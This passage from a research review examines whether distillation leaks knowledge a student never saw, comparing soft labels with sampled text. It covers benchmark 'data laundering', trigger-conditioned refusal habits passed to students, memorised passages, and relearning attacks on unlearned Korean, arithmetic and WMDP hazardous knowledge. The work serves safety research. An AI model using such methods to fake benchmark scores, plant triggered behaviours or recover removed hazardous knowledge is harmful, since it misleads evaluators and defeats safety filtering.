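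Deleting every sentence about quinces resembles the first test, so it would probably help little if the student still received the full probabilities for the remaining text. Masking the word "quinces" in the tables resembles the second test and should work better, at least for facts whose answer is that word. The second test probably exaggerates the benefit of masking, because its false zeros also trained the student to avoid the class.

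### A language model with 6,000 random facts

The test closest to a real language model used GPT-2. Behrens and Zdeborová generated 6,000 sequences of three random numbers and randomly assigned each to one of 1,000 classes. They replaced the part of GPT-2 that predicts the next token with a classifier, trained a teacher on all 6,000 sequences, and computed its soft labels at a temperature of 20. Three students, also starting from pretrained GPT-2, trained on different fractions of the sequences.

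| Sequences the student saw | Sequences withheld | Accuracy on withheld sequences | Withheld sequences answered correctly | Bits per withheld fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 4,800 | 21.3% | about 1,020 | 1.4 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 52.4% | about 1,570 | 4.2 |
| 4,800 | 1,200 | 65.2% | about 780 | 5.6 |

Guessing would give 0.1%. The last column uses the earlier conversion from accuracy to bits, and complete knowledge of a class would be about 10 bits. The student trained on the fewest facts may be the most worrying, since it trained on 1,200 and learned almost as many more that it was never shown.

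The first version of the paper leaves the teacher's accuracy blank, but the students' scores suggest it was high. The students matched about 99.5% of the random classes in their training data. They could have learned those classes only from the teacher, so the teacher must have memorised nearly all of them.

Counting equations doesn't explain this leak, because the largest training set supplied 4.8 million probabilities, too few to determine the roughly 124 million weights in even the smallest GPT-2. The students never reached 100% on the withheld sequences, even in some attempts with different settings. The later version of *Dataset distillation for memorized data*, accepted for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, links perfect recovery to matching the teacher on every possible input, but only for linear classifiers and networks with a single hidden layer.

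One possible explanation is that the sequences share numbers. Each number appears in about 18 of the 6,000 sequences, so a withheld sequence shares a number with about 50 others. If the teacher slightly raises the probability of the withheld sequence's class whenever one of those numbers appears, the student could infer the class from many small increases. The researchers didn't test this, but they could easily do so with sequences that have no numbers in common. If the explanation is right, facts about Bresk might leak in the same way, because they share towns, crops and years.

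Knowledge can also leak through the teacher's embeddings, which are its internal representations of the inputs. The workshop paper *Knowledge Distillation for Random Data* (Behrens, 2025) reports that students learned withheld pairs when they trained on similarities between these embeddings. The effect also appeared with randomised real-world data.

These experiments differ from ordinary distillation in several ways. The teacher and student had the same kind of architecture, and in the GPT-2 experiments they also started from the same pretrained weights. All the student's inputs came from the list the teacher had memorised, which corresponds to on-topic transfer data. In a classifier, every example also comes with the teacher's probabilities for all 1,000 answers. In running text, the probabilities at most positions mainly reflect grammar and subject, and a planted year would show up clearly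 only where a year could come next. A student trained on ordinary text might therefore need far more of it to learn as much.

### Benchmark answers through medical questions

In an earlier paper, *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) tested whether a developer could inflate a model's benchmark score without training that model on the benchmark. They trained teachers on the test questions and answers of GPQA, a graduate-level science test, or MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad exam-style test. They then distilled each teacher into a student using transfer data from a different source, either medical exam questions (MedMCQA) or school reading-comprehension questions (RACE).

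The student's loss was a weighted average of two terms. The first compared the student's answers with the correct answers to the medical or reading questions, and the second compared the student's outputs with the teacher's. Only the second term could give the student any information about the benchmark.

Most of the models were versions of GPT-2 or BERT, an early Google language model, and some of these were cut down to two layers. The table shows their scores in percent and the share recovered, taking the contaminated teacher's score as the ceiling.

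| Student and test | Questions used for distillation | Ordinary training | Contaminated teacher | Student | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer BERT, GPQA | Medical | 25.8 | 95.5 | 73.9 | 69% |
| Two-layer BERT, GPQA | Reading | 25.8 | 95.5 | 69.2 | 62% |
| Two-layer BERT, MMLU-Redux | Medical | 25.3 | 99.6 | 62.3 | 50% |
| Two-layer BERT, MMLU-Redux | Reading | 25.3 | 99.6 | 47.1 | 29% |
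| Two-layer GPT-2, GPQA | Medical | 26.8 | 100.0 | 43.0 | 22% |
| Two-layer GPT-2, MMLU-Redux | Medical | 25.1 | 95.5 | 33.2 | 11% |

A two-layer BERT can't do graduate-level science. After ordinary training it scored about 25% on GPQA, the score expected from guessing. After distillation it scored 73.9%, close to the 77.3% of o1, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. This result fits the derivation for linear models, which shows that any sufficiently varied inputs can expose what the teacher has memorised.

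The student's score also depends on the loss function. When Mansurov and colleagues trained the BERT student only to match the teacher, it reached about 75% with the squared difference between the two models' logits and about 72% with KL divergence. For GPT-2 the best scores were 43% and 39%. At very high temperatures, distillation amounts to matching logits directly, so this agrees with the finding that high temperatures expose more of what a teacher has memorised. Even when the teacher's outputs made up only a tenth of the squared-difference loss, the BERT student scored 48.5%.

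Their results for larger models are harder to interpret. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 47.5% on MMLU-Redux after distillation on medical questions, but the paper gives no score for the same model distilled from a clean teacher. Llama models can already answer many of the questions on such exams, so the model might have reached that score without any leaked answers.

### Why eight other benchmarks leaked so little

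Luo, Vázquez and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. On eight text-classification benchmarks, the gains from a contaminated teacher were always smaller than the gains from training directly on the test data, and were statistically insignificant in all but two cases. They suggest that developers could use distillation to clean up a contaminated model.

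According to a summary of *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?* on the website Papernotes, the researchers trained two BERT teachers for each benchmark, one on the clean training set and one on a set of the same size in which test examples had replaced some of the originals. They distilled both into DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, using only the clean training set, and repeated everything with five random seeds. The clean teacher's student is the control that *Data Laundering* lacked.

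On tweet sentiment, direct training on the test examples raised accuracy by 25.7 points, and distillation from the contaminated teacher raised it by 3.3. On five of the eight benchmarks, according to the summary, students recovered roughly 10% to 14% of the gain from direct training. The summary marks all five gains as significant, but the paper's abstract reports only two significant gains. The effects are small in both accounts. On two other benchmarks, students recovered more than 40%, but the results varied too much between runs for either gain to be significant.

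The BERT student in *Data Laundering* scored 48 points above random guessing, and its score varied by less than one point over three runs. The experiment used GPQA's hardest subset, which has 198 questions, so a guesser's score has a standard error of about 3 points. These figures don't support the summary's further objection that the student was so close to guessing that its results can't be told apart from noise. A fairer objection is that few developers would use a two-layer model that knows nothing about the subject.

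Differences in design probably explain most of the disagreement. Mansurov and colleagues trained their teachers only on the test, so what the teachers had memorised shaped their outputs on every medical question. In the later study, the contaminated teachers also trained on thousands of ordinary examples, and the students then trained on those teachers' outputs for similar examples. Clean and contaminated teachers would give similar answers on such examples, leaving the students little to learn about the test.

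The students also had different amounts left to learn. DistilBERT could learn to classify tweets or film reviews from the clean training set, so leaked knowledge could raise its score only on the examples it still got wrong. The two-layer BERT could not learn graduate science from the medical or reading questions themselves, so nearly every correct answer beyond chance had to come through the teacher.

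Luo and colleagues tested part of this explanation by making the training data less like the test data. For two benchmarks on which the effect had been negligible, they divided each training set into five parts by similarity to the test examples. According to the summary, the contaminated teacher's advantage on one benchmark, a test of emotion recognition, rose from 5.9 points with the most similar part to 8.2 with the least similar. The gain from direct contamination hardly changed.

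Even 5.9 points is far more than the 0.7 points on the same benchmark with its full training set. Each part held only a fifth of the data, and the researchers added the test examples to it instead of replacing training examples with them. Both changes made the test examples a larger share of what the teacher learned, and the smaller training set left the student with more to gain. A student trained on a filtered dataset is in a similar position, because it can't learn much about the filtered subject except from the teacher. *Data Laundering* may therefore be the better guide to what such a student could gain, even though its models were so small.

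One of its findings seems to point the other way, because the medical questions leaked more than the reading questions and were also more like GPQA. With a similarity cut-off of 0.5, Mansurov and colleagues found 47 closely matching pairs between the medical set and GPQA, and two between the reading set and GPQA. But the student could not have learned the answers legitimately from either set. The more similar questions may have drawn out more of what the teacher had memorised.

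It is also unclear whether individual answers leaked in the later study. For each test example, Luo and colleagues compared how much direct contamination changed the probability of a wrong answer with how much distillation changed it. If distillation passed on a weaker version of the memorised answers, both should have helped with the same examples, but the correlation between the two changes was never higher than 0.32.

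The students may instead have inherited the teacher's general knowledge of what the test examples are like, which helps most when those examples differ from the training set. Training a control teacher on fresh examples from the same source as the test would show how much of the gain this explains.

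## Direct comparisons of sampled text and soft labels

Most experiments on screened text and on soft labels used different teachers, students and tests, so their results don't show which channel leaks more. A direct comparison trains one student on a teacher's sampled text and a matched student on the same teacher's soft labels. Nobody appears to have done this with invented facts in a language model. The closest match is the random function that Dubiński and colleagues taught their teacher.

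Both students trained on the same screened text with the same settings, but only the soft-label student learned even part of the function. It retained some of what it had learned when the researchers wrote the input numbers as English words. Its R² fell from 0.38 to 0.16, while the teacher's fell from 0.92 to 0.49. The main weakness of the comparison is that sampled text gives a noisier signal, so settings that suit soft labels may not suit it.

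Sampled text did work for the rule about answering in French, but it took far more data. Three students trained on soft labels for about 90,000 number sequences answered in French on 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8% of prompts with female names. The student trained on sampled text had 4.5 million sequences, peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. This suggests that soft labels are about 50 times as efficient, but the two experiments also differed in how the researchers made the teacher, which layers they trained and how they selected the sequences. The gap is also much smaller when repeats are counted, because the soft-label students went through their sequences 16 times and so processed about 1.4 million examples, while the text-trained student needed 3.4 million to start following the rule.

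Tang and colleagues also found that soft labels passed on a preference for an animal more consistently than sampled text, and with less training. A few hundred distinct texts, reused many times, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. However, their text-trained students trained on number sequences, while their soft-label students trained on continuations of ordinary documents, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the channel from the effect of the transfer data.

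The researchers also varied how much of the teacher's probability table the student received. Transfer was strongest when the loss used only the teacher's 5 to 30 most likely tokens out of 50,304. With a single token, which is close to training on the teacher's top choice, the students became so bad at ordinary language that the researchers excluded them. An experimenter with planted facts could vary the number of tokens in the same way to measure how leakage changes between one token and the full table.

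### Exam knowledge through four channels

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, from October 2026, compares the channels on more realistic material. The researchers trained teachers from two open model families, Qwen3 and Gemma, on multiple-choice questions from GPQA or ARC-Challenge. Each teacher had two students, one of its own size and one smaller. The transfer data was either 3,000 number sequences or the teacher's answers to 3,000 ordinary questions, and contained no exam questions or answers. For each kind of data, one version of each student trained on the text and another on the teacher's 1,000 highest logits at every position of the same text.

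The table shows the results in percentage points. The average gains are over four students, each compared with itself before distillation. The leakage columns cover only Qwen3-0.6B, the one model with a clean-teacher control.

| Transfer data and channel | GPQA, average gain | GPQA, leakage | ARC-Challenge, average gain | ARC-Challenge, leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequences, sampled text | 3.17 | 1.52 | 2.35 | 8.87 |
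| Number sequences, soft labels | 1.90 | 1.01 | 1.92 | 3.50 |
| Ordinary questions, sampled text | 4.81 | 5.05 | 3.16 | 8.02 |
| Ordinary questions, soft labels | 4.81 | 4.04 | 2.50 | 7.68 |

Sampled text leaked more than soft labels in all four controlled comparisons, but most of the differences are tiny. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, the leakage figures for the two channels differ by one question on number sequences and two on ordinary questions. Each figure comes from a single training run.

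The only large difference is on ARC-Challenge with number sequences, where text leaked 5.4 points more than soft labels. Most of this difference comes from the controls, the students of the clean teacher, which scored 47.4% with text and 52.0% with soft labels. The students of the exam-trained teacher scored 56.3% with text and 55.5% with soft labels. An unusually bad run for the text-trained control could have produced most of the gap, so the experiment gives no good reason to think that either channel passes on exam knowledge better.

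The average gains are even weaker evidence about leakage. On number sequences, part of the average GPQA gain may come from the extra training, since a clean teacher also raised the smallest model's score. The ARC averages have the opposite problem, because the larger Gemma teacher had no improvement to pass on. It scored 88.6% after exam training, down from 89.4%.

### Facts or skill at the test

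The GPQA teachers had trained on all 448 questions in the main set, including the 198 in the test, so their students could have picked up actual answers. The researchers shuffled the options between training and testing, so remembering that the answer to a question was "C" wouldn't have helped.

But the teachers had also practised reading four options and replying with one letter. A small model's letter answers may understate its knowledge, for instance because it chooses "A" too often. If distillation corrected that habit, the model's score could rise without it learning any GPQA answers. Comparison with the clean teacher can't rule this out, because that teacher had no such practice.

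The ARC results make this explanation more plausible, because the largest leak in the table comes from a teacher that had not trained on the test questions. The student may have picked up general science knowledge from that teacher, or just skill at the test's format.

A better GPQA control would be a teacher trained on the 250 questions outside the Diamond subset. This teacher would learn the format and style of the questions but not the answers to the test. If its student gained as much as the student of the fully trained teacher, the gain would not depend on leaked answers.

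Invented facts would give a clearer result, because skill at the format doesn't help a student that knows nothing about the subject. Suppose one teacher trains on multiple-choice questions about both Bresk and school science. Its student then answers the ARC test and questions about Bresk, such as in which of four years the frost came to Tovin. If the student improves on ARC but stays at the chance level of 25% on Bresk, the teacher has passed on a skill or general knowledge, but no detectable facts about Bresk. If the student reaches 35% on Bresk while a control student, whose teacher trained on shuffled answers, stays at 25%, facts about Bresk have leaked. An improvement on ARC would show that the distillation had some effect, so a score of 25% on Bresk couldn't be blamed on a failed distillation.

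### A conditional refusal habit

The same researchers found a large difference between the channels when they gave teachers a habit instead of exam knowledge. These teachers refused any prompt containing a particular trigger and answered normally otherwise. The transfer data included no examples of the habit. Averaged over four triggers and four students, text-trained students refused 1.7% of triggered prompts, about the same as the 2.2% before distillation. Soft-label students refused 20.5%, and one reached 85.5%.

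Exact matching missed all of the students' refusals because it counted only answers containing the teachers' usual refusal sentence, and the students had learned to refuse in their own words. A language model judge recognised these refusals and agreed with human labels on 98% of a sample of 50 answers. With exact matching, both channels would have looked equally safe.

The text-trained students may also have changed more than their answers suggest. The researchers measured the probability each student assigned to the teacher's refusal sentence after a triggered prompt. In the larger Gemma student, the typical probability per token rose from about 4% to 25% after training on the teacher's answers to ordinary questions, and to 56% after training on soft labels for those answers. This measure had no clean-teacher control, so the rise after training on text could reflect a general change in how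 the student writes.

The paper's explanation is that exam training changes the teacher's outputs at many positions, while a conditional habit leaves them unchanged when the trigger is absent. The second claim can't be quite right, because soft labels passed on some of the habit even when the trigger was a rare word unlikely to appear in ordinary questions. The teacher's probabilities must have changed slightly without the trigger, though apparently too little to show up in 3,000 sampled answers. With a thousand times as much sampled text, the habit might have been passed on that way too, as the French rule eventually was.

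A planted fact is probably more like the refusal habit than like exam skill. The year of Tovin's frost matters only when a prompt concerns Tovin, and it should hardly affect an answer about bicycles. On unrelated transfer data, facts about Bresk should therefore pass through soft labels before they pass through sampled text.

### Passages that only the teacher had memorised

Research on privacy has produced a different ranking. *Swing Distillation* (2022) reported that soft labels can pass on private information from a teacher's training data. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) compared sampled text with soft labels on exact recall of web text. The paper's August revision reports that sampled text was riskier.

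The teacher was a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters, fine-tuned on a million web passages. The two students had 1.4 billion parameters each. One trained on the teacher's soft labels for the same passages, at a temperature of 2. The other trained on text the teacher generated by continuing the first 50 tokens of each passage, always choosing the most likely next token. The researchers also trained a baseline model of the students' size on the original passages. To test a model, they gave it the first 50 tokens of a passage and counted the passage as memorised only if the model's next 50 tokens matched the original exactly.

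The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the baseline had not. The soft-label students inherited 18 of them (0.9%), and the text-trained student inherited 50 (2.6%).

The count of 18 combines three training runs with different seeds, and a passage counts if any of the three students could recite it. The baseline also combines three runs, but the paper doesn't give the number of runs behind the 50. If the 50 comes from one run, the comparison favours the text-trained student, and the true difference per run is larger than it looks. If it comes from three, the comparison is fair. The direction of the difference is the same in both cases.

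The two channels also seem to pass on many of the same passages. The text-trained student memorised 46 passages that neither the soft-label students nor the baseline had memorised, and the teacher knew about 80% of these, or roughly 37. So of the 50 passages passed on through text, about 13 were also among the 18 passed on through soft labels. Some passages are apparently easier to inherit than others through either channel.

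Nobody screened the text, so these numbers aren't evidence that screened text is riskier than soft labels. When the teacher had memorized a passage, it wrote out the exact words that the test later required. The text-trained student therefore trained on all 1,955 passages verbatim, about four times each, but learned only 50. Four exposures were also too few for most facts in Lu and Zhang's experiments.

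The measure also isn't the same as leakage. It leaves out every passage that the baseline could learn directly, including many that the students also memorised. The experiment didn't include a student whose teacher had never seen the passages, so we can't tell how many of the 18 a student would have recited anyway. In a separate experiment closer to pretraining, a soft-label student recited 92 passages that neither its teacher nor the baseline could. The 18 could therefore include a fair number of passages that the student didn't get from its teacher's memory.

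The low rate of inheritance may also be specific to the Pythia models. Of the 706 passages that the Pythia students could reproduce, 18 (about 3%) were passages that only the teacher had memorised. On the same kind of web text, the share was 13% for a student in the OLMo-2 family and 27% for one in the Qwen-3 family. Borkar and colleagues report the comparison between soft labels and sampled text only for Pythia.

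### Translation models

Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, found that sampled text can make a student memorise more than direct training does. They trained large translation models on between 12 and 48 million sentence pairs and used them to translate the same source sentences. They then trained smaller models on these translations, and baseline models of the same size on the original ones. They trained no students on soft labels, so the results don't show whether sampled text or soft labels leak more.

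The students produced exact copies of the original translations 3.4% more often than the baselines. This is surprising because the teachers had reproduced only 18.4% of those translations, so the students had never seen the rest. But the students may not have memorised more. They were also better translators than the baselines, and a better translator will match a reference more often simply by translating correctly.

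In a stricter test, a model had to produce the whole translation after seeing at most three-quarters of the source. Of the translations that a model reproduced, the share that passed this test was 57% higher for the students. General knowledge could still explain some cases. For example, a student read the Polish for "representation of Trinidad and Tobago", without the words about football, and produced "Trinidad and Tobago national football team", which a model could guess. Guessing is unlikely to explain another case, in which a student added the name of a website from its teacher's translation although the name was missing from the shortened source.

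The students reproduced very little when the teacher had been unsure of its translation. Sampled text therefore seems to carry mainly what the teacher is confident about, at least when the teacher always gives its best answer. Dankers and Raunak also reduced memorisation by changing the teacher. After they trained it for 200 more steps on high-quality examples, its students passed the stricter test about 24% less often, but the results varied so much between language pairs that the size of the benefit is uncertain.

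### Why the rankings differ

The comparisons asked for different kinds of knowledge, and their students trained on different text.

| Study | What the teacher had learned | Did the transfer text state it? | How the researchers tested it | Channel that passed on more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubiński and colleagues | A random function | No | Answers for new inputs | Soft labels |
| Tang and colleagues | A favourite animal | No | Probability of the animal's name | Soft labels |
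| *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* | Exam questions | No | Choice of a letter | Neither clearly |
| *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* | A conditional refusal habit | No | Refusals found by a judge | Soft labels |
| Borkar and colleagues | Web passages | Yes, word for word | Exact recall of 50 tokens | Sampled text |

Sampled text clearly beat soft labels only where the text contained the answers. This is probably the main reason for the conflict, though nobody has tested it by running both channels with and without the answers in the text. The twelve-student design for Bresk would test it if the experimenter added soft labels on the unscreened text. If the explanation is right, sampled text should roughly match or beat soft labels before screening and do much worse than them afterwards.

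Half of this test has been done for soft labels. Borkar and colleagues removed the 706 passages that their soft-label students had memorised from the distillation data, then distilled again from the same teacher, which had still memorised those passages. This time only four passages were memorised, none of them among the 706. Soft labels for nearly a million other passages apparently did not enable the student to recite any of the removed ones.

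By contrast, a GPT-2 student in *Dataset distillation for memorized data* learned up to 65% of the random facts withheld from it, but its test was much easier. It had to choose one class for each sequence, while the Pythia student had to get 50 tokens right in a row. If a model has a 98% chance of getting each token right, and the chances are independent, it will recite 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, of passages correctly. At 90% per token, it will recite about 0.5%. A student could therefore learn a good deal about a passage and still fail this test. The removal experiment is good evidence against verbatim leakage of unseen passages, but weak evidence about leakage of the facts in them.

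Researchers have directly tested how much the scoring method matters only for the refusal habit, where the same answers scored 0% by one method and up to 85.5% by another. For memorised passages, Borkar and colleagues tried a looser score that accepted close matches, and the soft-label student still memorised about half as much as the baseline. They did not report that score for the text-trained student, so we can't tell from their results whether the ranking of the channels depends on exact recall.

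The subject of the transfer data also matters, at least for soft labels. In the refusal experiments, soft-label students refused 31.0% of triggered prompts after training on ordinary questions and 9.9% after training on number sequences. Text-trained students stayed near zero with both. Refusal rates were highest for a trigger made of common words that also appeared in the ordinary questions. Gemma students picked up the refusal habit from number sequences better when the trigger was itself a number, though Qwen students showed little sign of this. Nobody has tried the equivalent test for facts about Bresk, which would use transfer data that mentions fruit or bell towers but not the country.

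The effect of the student's size is harder to isolate. With the most effective trigger and ordinary questions, soft labels produced refusal rates of 69.0% and 85.5% in students as large as their teachers, and 19.0% and 56.5% in smaller ones. But the larger students also started from the same weights as their teachers, which strengthens subliminal transfer. An experimenter could separate the two effects by adding a student of the teacher's size with different starting weights.

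Borkar and colleagues offer their own explanation, based on model size. Ordinary training pushes a model to give one particular token a high probability at each position, so a small model memorises difficult passages that it can't otherwise predict. With soft labels, it can learn a flatter distribution when it can't match the teacher. To support this, they examined 696 passages that the teacher and baseline had memorised but the soft-label students had not. The baseline gave the right words a high probability even though its predictions were otherwise uncertain. The students were also uncertain, but they gave the right words a low probability.

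Those measurements fit the explanation but don't establish it, and one result fits badly. The text-trained student also had a single target token at each position, so it should have memorised much more than the soft-label students. It inherited more passages from the teacher, but its overall memorisation rate was the same as theirs, at 0.07% of all passages, compared with 0.17% for the baseline. This may be partly because its training text contained the original wording only where the teacher could reproduce it. That can't be the whole reason, because the student failed to memorise 699 passages that the teacher had written out correctly and the baseline had learned.

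### The opposite effects of temperature

Studies disagree about how temperature affects leakage through soft labels. Borkar and colleagues found that a higher distillation temperature made students memorise fewer passages, but Behrens and Zdeborová found that it made students recover more of the facts they had never seen. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023) also reports greater privacy risk at higher temperatures, measured by membership inference, which means working out whether a particular example was in the teacher's training data.

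The results can all be right, because the three tests depend on different parts of the probability table. Exact recall depends on the top token. Suppose the teacher's logit for the right next word is 8, and there are 1,000 alternatives with logits of 0. At T = 1 the right word has a probability of

e⁸ / (e⁸ + 1,000) ≈ 75%

At T = 2 it has

e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1,000) ≈ 5%

and the alternatives share the other 95%. A student that matched the teacher perfectly at T = 2 would have the same logits, up to a constant, and would still give the right word 75% when the temperature went back to 1. But a student with 1.4 billion parameters can't match a 12-billion-parameter teacher perfectly. At a high temperature, an error on any of the alternatives costs it nearly as much as an error on the right word, so it uses much of its limited capacity on words that don't matter for recitation.

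For held-out facts, the useful information is in the probabilities of the alternative answers, and a higher temperature gives the small differences between them more weight. The students in *Dataset distillation for memorized data* were also mostly as large as their teachers, so they could match the full set of probabilities more closely. Membership inference needs even less information, since a faint statistical trace can show that an example was in the training data even when no model can reproduce it.

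Each temperature effect has been measured in its own setting, but this explanation for the disagreement is untested. If it is right, a student as large as its teacher should lose little exact recall as the temperature rises, while a much smaller one should lose a lot. This could be tested with one teacher that has memorised 2,000 short passages about Bresk. Students of two sizes would train on soft labels for half the passages at temperatures of 1, 2 and 10, then recite those passages and answer questions about the rest.

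Temperature may also account for part of the difference between 18 and 50 inherited passages. The soft-label students trained at a temperature of 2, which reduces exact recall. The teacher wrote the text for the other student by always taking its most likely token, equivalent to a temperature of zero, which gives a memorised passage the best chance of appearing intact. If the teacher had sampled at T = 1 with a 98% chance of each correct token, it would have reproduced only about a third of its memorised passages without an error in the 50 tokens tested. At T = 1, soft labels would probably have passed on more than 18 passages and sampled text fewer than 50, so the ranking might not hold.

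## Harmless real subjects as stand-ins

The experiments so far have planted little knowledge: a few thousand random pairs, a rule about female names, an exam of a few hundred questions. Medicine or the Korean language fills millions of web pages. A teacher learns such a subject throughout pretraining and connects it to subjects the student is allowed to learn. The knowledge developers filter out for safety has the same features. An experimenter can treat medicine as forbidden and test whether it leaks through text about biology.

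Real subjects allow less precise measurement than invented facts. The experimenter has no complete list of the teacher's medical facts and can't count how many reached the student, so most of the studies below measure a model's average loss on text from the domain. A real subject also has no agreed boundary, and a student trained on filtered data usually knows some of it before distillation.

### Where the subject ends

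*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* removed medicine from the pretraining data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, while trying to keep biology. Its definition of medicine includes virology, neurology and human physiology, but leaves out psychiatry, epidemiology, pregnancy and childcare. Another team could reasonably count pregnancy as medicine, and would then treat a student's knowledge of pregnancy as leakage when this definition would not.

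Ordinary documents also mix subjects. The researchers' classifier found at least one medical token in about 77% of the pages in a collection of educational web pages. A second classifier, which judged whole pages, flagged 18% of the collection, but only about half the tokens in the flagged pages were medical. A filter that deletes whole pages therefore removes a lot of non-medical text and still leaves scattered medical passages for the student to learn from.

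The studies in this section use five stand-ins, some with much sharper boundaries than others. Even languages overlap in training data. GPT-2's developers trained it on English pages, some of which quoted a little French, and found that it could handle some basic French.

| Stand-in domain | What the student may know | How clear the boundary is |
|---|---|---|
| Korean text | English text | Very clear, because Korean has its own script |
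| Multiplication and division | Addition and subtraction | Clear on the page, but a product is a repeated sum |
| Children's stories in Spanish | The same stories in English | Clear, though the languages share an alphabet and some words |
| Wikipedia articles on biology | All other articles | Blurred, because articles on medicine and chemistry contain biology |
| Medicine | Biology and everything else | Blurred, and dependent on the definition |

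Korean is an easy case for text screening because a short program can delete every sentence that contains a Korean character and mask most Korean tokens in a table of probabilities. Neither is possible for medicine, so an experimenter who finds that screening stops Korean from leaking can't assume it would work for a technical subject.

### Distilling a suppressed teacher

Lee and colleagues carried out the most complete distillation experiments on stand-in domains. In the relearning test described earlier, their student had learned Korean before distillation and kept a hidden ability to relearn it. Their main experiments instead used students with random starting weights and no prior knowledge.

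In the language experiment, the unwanted domain was Korean. The teacher had 100 million parameters and had trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean. In the arithmetic experiment, the unwanted domain was multiplication and division. That teacher had 300 million parameters and had trained on English text mixed with equations and word problems covering all four operations.

Before distillation, Lee and colleagues trained each teacher to suppress the unwanted domain. They tried three unlearning methods:

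- Gradient difference raises the loss on unwanted text while keeping it low on wanted text.
- Maximum entropy trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it reads unwanted text.
- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal activations in a random direction when it reads unwanted text.

These methods took at most 500 training steps and needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. Maximum entropy raised the Korean loss from 3.47 to 12.38, while the English loss rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. A model that gave equal probability to every token in its vocabulary of about 256,000 would have a loss of 12.45, so the teacher's predictions on Korean text had become nearly uniform. But a little fine-tuning brought the Korean back, which shows that it was still in the teacher's weights.

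Lee and colleagues then trained a student of the same architecture, starting from random weights, to match the suppressed teacher's whole probability distribution. They used the forward KL divergence as the loss and the teacher's original training text, half of which was Korean. On the Korean text, the student's target was the suppressed teacher's output distribution rather than the actual next word.

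The relearning test compared this student with its suppressed teacher and with a model trained from scratch on filtered data. Each round of fine-tuning used about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic, and Lee and colleagues tried ten learning rates. The suppressed teachers recovered quickly, but their students learned much more slowly, in some cases about as slowly as the model trained on filtered data. This held for both the most effective learning rate and the average over all ten.

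RMU gave the weakest result, on arithmetic. Before suppression, the teacher solved about 87% of problems of both kinds. The table shows how two of the methods affected the teacher.

| Suppression method | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 80% | 1.3% |
| RMU | 62% | 6.8% |

The RMU teacher's student still relearned multiplication and division more slowly than its teacher, but it was further from the filtered model than the other students. Lee and colleagues suggest that distillation works less well when the suppression method separates wanted from unwanted skills poorly. Perhaps the student instead picked up more multiplication because its teacher still showed more. However, the RMU teacher was also worse at addition, and one weak case isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

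Arithmetic is an awkward domain for a relearning test. The multiplication problems used whole numbers from 1 to 20, so only 400 were possible, and the fine-tuning data probably included most of the test problems. A model could have scored well by memorising the answers during fine-tuning. The comparison with a filtered model shows how fast a model without hidden knowledge does this, but the overlap makes a small head start from hidden knowledge hard to see.

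### Why an intact teacher would differ

These experiments don't show how much an ordinary teacher leaks, because Lee and colleagues had trained all of these teachers to suppress the unwanted domain. A bilingual teacher without that training would give high probabilities to the correct Korean words, and a student that matched those probabilities over a billion tokens of Korean would learn Korean.

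The experiments measure only how much of the knowledge left in a teacher's weights leaks through outputs that no longer display it. Very little seems to. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data*, by contrast, GPT-2 students learned many facts they had never seen from soft labels. The teachers in that study answered correctly, whereas the maximum-entropy teacher gave nearly uniform probabilities on Korean text. Starting weights may also matter, since the GPT-2 students shared their teacher's pretrained weights and the students here started from random ones.

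Lee and colleagues also tried students that started partway between the suppressed teacher and random weights. They computed the starting weights as

θ(start) = (1 − α) · θ(suppressed teacher) + α · β · N

where N is random noise, β sets its size and α sets how much of the teacher is lost. They then distilled until the student had recovered at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted domain, or had gone through the pretraining data once. For Korean, resistance to relearning rose roughly in proportion to α. For arithmetic, it improved meaningfully only when α was 0.55 or more. At the strongest settings, the students resisted relearning about as well as models trained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the compute.

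Knowledge can reach a student through its starting weights as well as through the teacher's outputs. If a developer makes a small student by removing layers from an unfiltered teacher, the student might already have some of the unwanted knowledge before distillation begins. A leakage experiment therefore needs a student whose weights have never been part of a model with that knowledge.

With a small change, the language experiment would test leakage directly. The experimenter would leave the bilingual teacher intact and distil it into a student with random weights, using English text with every Korean character deleted. A second student would learn from an English-only teacher on the same text. If the first student then learned Korean faster than the second, the difference would be leakage through the teacher's probabilities on English text. Lee and colleagues already had both teachers but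 didn't report this comparison.

### The test on WMDP

Lee and colleagues also tested their method on hazardous knowledge, using the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. They used Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with 2 billion parameters. Retraining a model of that size from random weights would have taken far more compute than they had, so they suppressed the hazardous knowledge with maximum entropy or RMU, shrank every weight by a quarter, and used distillation to repair the damage. The transfer data was 300 million tokens, mostly from web pages, Wikipedia and chat. That is 0.015% of the amount Google used to train the model.

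They then attacked the repaired models with seven kinds of fine-tuning at several learning rates. In both subjects and with both suppression methods, the repaired models regained their WMDP scores more slowly than models that had only been suppressed. But the repaired models also lost about 5 points on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. Other unlearning methods had a similar trade-off between removing hazardous knowledge and keeping general ability, so the advantage was much less clear than for Korean.

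More damage to the weights might have removed more of the knowledge, but the model couldn't recover from it. With its weights shrunk by 35%, the model scored 37% on MMLU after distillation, down from 55% originally. With them shrunk by 60%, it scored 25%, which is no better than guessing. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of transfer data, since the students in the language experiment needed about 35% of the pretraining text to recover from similar damage.

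The WMDP test is even further from ordinary distillation than the Korean one. The teacher was suppressed, and the student began with three-quarters of each teacher weight's value, so the test gives almost no information about how much a filtered student would learn from an intact teacher.

### Leakage as equivalent exposure

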